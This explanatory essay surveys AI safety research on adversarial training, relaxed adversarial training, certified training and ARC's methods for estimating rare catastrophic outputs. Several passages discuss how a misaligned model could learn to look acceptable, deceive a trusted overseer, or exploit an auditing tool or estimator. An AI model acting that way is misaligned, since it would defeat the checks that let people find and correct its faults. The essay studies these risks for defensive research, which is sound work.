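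Redwood Research, an AI safety group, used adversarial training to teach a filter to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt (Ziegler et al., 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). This doubled the time that people with a specialised search tool needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes, which is an improvement but far from a guarantee of reliability.

Verification would cover failures that nobody finds. Christiano saw two obstacles to it: the complexity of large models and the lack of a formal specification of catastrophic behaviour. Developers might overcome the first by training the model to be easy to verify, as certified training does for small networks. The second looked harder, but one suggestion was to use a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification.

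Christiano also described verification as a contest with an adversary who has extra options. IBP fits this description because it in effect lets the adversary choose combinations of hidden values that no input produces. If this adversary can't make the network fail, no real input can. The extra options make the worst case easy to compute, and Christiano hoped a similar relaxation could work without a formal specification.

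### What relaxed adversarial training minimises

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, called a pseudo-input, rather than produce a specific input. An example is "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on such inputs.

The target is acceptable behaviour, a notion Hubinger takes from Christiano. It has to meet two conditions. A model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average must be good enough for its users, and requiring acceptability must not make the task much harder. A model can make honest mistakes, or do nothing useful, and still behave acceptably.

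Training adds this penalty to the model's ordinary loss:

penalty(M) = P( α(x) ) · P( C(M, x) | α(x) ), with α = Adv(M)

- M is the model, and x is a random input from those it will meet in use.
- Adv(M) is the pseudo-input that the adversary chooses for M. It is a condition α, and α(x) means that x meets it.
- C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x.
- P is the overseer's estimate of a probability, and the bar means "given that".

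The overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, for example a person who can consult it. If the overseer thinks that one input in a million will contain the factors, and that the model would then misbehave with 30% probability, the penalty is 0.0000003.

Even with exact probabilities, the penalty would be a lower bound on the total probability of misbehaviour rather than an upper bound, because the product is the probability that an input fits the description and the model misbehaves on it. It equals the total only if the description covers essentially every input on which the model misbehaves. The adversary could guarantee this by answering "any input on which M behaves unacceptably", but the overseer would then have to estimate the probability of misbehaviour without the adversary's help.

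### The comparison with certified training

| | Certified training | Relaxed adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | The perturbation ball | Everything the model may meet in use |
| Specification | The correct label throughout the ball | Acceptable behaviour |
| Relaxation | Layer outputs, including impossible ones | Descriptions of inputs, including ones nobody can construct |
| Measure | A bound computed from the weights | An overseer's estimate |
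| Slack | Never negative | Estimated minus true risk, which can be negative |

Both methods can penalise a model for its behaviour on inputs that can't occur. In certified training, this discourages useful cancellation in the network. In relaxed adversarial training, an unrestricted adversary could propose the description "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and hardly any useful model could avoid failing on it. Christiano's version therefore restricts which descriptions count. Hubinger's first factor instead gives little weight to unlikely descriptions, while IBP gives full weight to impossible combinations of hidden values.

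This weighting can also give too little weight to the cases that matter most. If the overseer assumes that the factors of RSA-2048 could appear only by chance, the penalty will be far too small to affect training, because a random 1,024-bit number has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of the two factors. To avoid this, the overseer has to recognise that someone might publish the factors.

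The analogy fails on soundness. Hubinger requires that whenever the overseer puts the risk below some level, the true risk is below it too. IBP meets the corresponding requirement by construction, for every network that training could reach, but nothing guarantees that an overseer will meet it. If one model has a true risk of one in a million and an estimated risk of one in 100,000, and another has a true risk of one in 1,000 and an estimated risk of one in a billion, minimising the estimate selects the second, and its low estimate does not limit the harm as a sound bound would.

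Hubinger also requires that there be an acceptable model that training can find and that the overseer can recognize as acceptable. This condition corresponds to the slack of the best network. Hubinger considers it the most critical condition, because an acceptable model that nobody can understand would look risky, and training would not select it. The proposal therefore depends on much better tools for seeing what a model computes.

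Hubinger's post contains no experiment on a trained model. Researchers have tested a simpler relaxation, latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations instead of its input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes it as a generalisation of adversarial training. The method resembles the attack stage of TAPS, but lacks the interval calculation that ensures the search region contains every hidden value a real input can produce.

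### Training against the measuring tool

Christiano warned in 2018 that training against a transparency tool, one that shows what a model is computing, might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He advised developers without great confidence in the tool to treat a catastrophic failure they discover as a near miss and seriously rework the project, not simply train the failure away.

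A reader of Hubinger's proposal raised a similar objection: training on the acceptability measure could teach a misaligned model to look acceptable, making its faults harder to detect. Hubinger replied that the measure only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, so the problem is ordinary overfitting. Hubinger hoped to use the measure to enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception. Neither side had experimental evidence.

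Hubinger also proposes having an earlier, trusted version of the model oversee the newer one, checking it often enough that it can't yet deceive its overseer. If a check finds unacceptable behaviour, developers search the saved versions for the point where the behaviour began and retrain from just before it. This requires knowing how quickly a model could learn to deceive its overseer, which nobody has measured.

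Keeping the tool out of training is a more direct safeguard. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, rates the risk that a model will exploit an AI system used to align it as high when that system supplies the training signal, and low to medium when it only audits the model. These ratings are subjective. If developers use an audit to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings, they still put some optimisation pressure on the auditing tool, much as tuning on test images puts some on the test set in certified training.

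John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, doubts that adversarial examples have much to do with Goodhart's law. Adversarial examples need an opponent who chooses a bad input, while under Goodhart's law the AI chooses an input that scores well. Maxwell suggests testing for the Goodhart problem directly: give a program noisy examples of an unknown function, and let it either guess where the function is highest or abstain. The objection is fair for attacks on a finished classifier, but not for certified training, where the optimiser chooses the weights and a Goodhart effect can occur without an opponent.

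### Proofs about what a model does

Compact proofs are sound, unlike an overseer's estimate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network's task was to pick the largest number in a short list. Running a network on every possible list proves its accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the list. A shorter proof replaces some of that work with an argument about what the weights compute.

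Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was noise in the weights that no explanation accounted for. A proof has to allow for the worst effect of each piece of noise, and these allowances accumulate, much like slack in IBP. The study only evaluated finished networks, so it doesn't show whether training them to improve the proven limit would cause a Goodhart effect.

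### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to estimate, rather than prove, how often a model would fail, without having to find a failure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) presents such estimates as the relaxation that relaxed adversarial training needs.

One method propagates a mean and a covariance matrix through the layers instead of the intervals used in IBP. In the linear network from the first section, with y = h₁ + h₂, it recovers the exact spread of y because the covariances capture how h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. In a network with ReLUs, it only approximates the distribution and can overestimate or underestimate how likely rare values are.

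An estimator that assumes features are independent can greatly underestimate the probability of a catastrophe. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1%. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰, but if the features always occurred together, the true probability would be 1%. A model trained to lower the estimate could do so by producing dependencies that the estimator misses.

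Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each estimator had to estimate how often the model would rank a given token (a word or part of a word) highest on random inputs, and could run the model only 65,536 times. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search, gave the best estimates. The second-best method doesn't need to find such an input. It splits each of the model's internal states into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so n samples yield n² artificial ones. Both methods beat ordinary sampling.

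The recombination method, though weaker, may be more useful for training. Wu and Hilton point out that minimising an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since both rely on finding bad inputs. The recombination method could provide a training signal even when no one can find such inputs. They didn't test this by training a model to lower either estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and found that the estimators fail in different ways. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned exactly zero, which would wrongly suggest nothing was left to fix. The recombination method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves step by step through the model's internal states towards the rare output, was less biased but more erratic, and sometimes severely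 underestimated.

The best estimator depends on which errors matter more. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. On this measure, the recombination method beat Parulekar and Liu's. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, their method won on two of the three models and tied on the third. For a safety check, a tendency to overestimate is better than a tendency to underestimate, but it doesn't provide a sound upper bound, because individual estimates can still be too low.

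These tests all concern single tokens, whereas *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers whole responses to a fixed query. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then correct for the alteration, which takes far fewer samples than waiting for harmful responses to occur naturally.

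ARC has since turned to simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates of average output that clearly beat random sampling on wide networks with random weights, and demonstrates training on such estimates. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Fischer and colleagues had already done similar training in 2022, using propagated means and covariances instead of individual images to train small networks on tasks such as MNIST. These methods are the closest counterparts to IBP training, but they use an approximation instead of a bound.

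The Alignment Research Center (ARC) eventually plans to train a powerful model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably low. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, says this needs an estimator that withstands optimisation against it. Any practical analysis of a finished network might fail to reveal what its weights compute, so the proposed safeguard is to record structure as training adds it. ARC doesn't yet have a worked example of using such structure to improve an estimate, and it has done little work on real-world inputs or on defining the behaviour to reward.

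In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that every behaviour of a trained network has an explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds.
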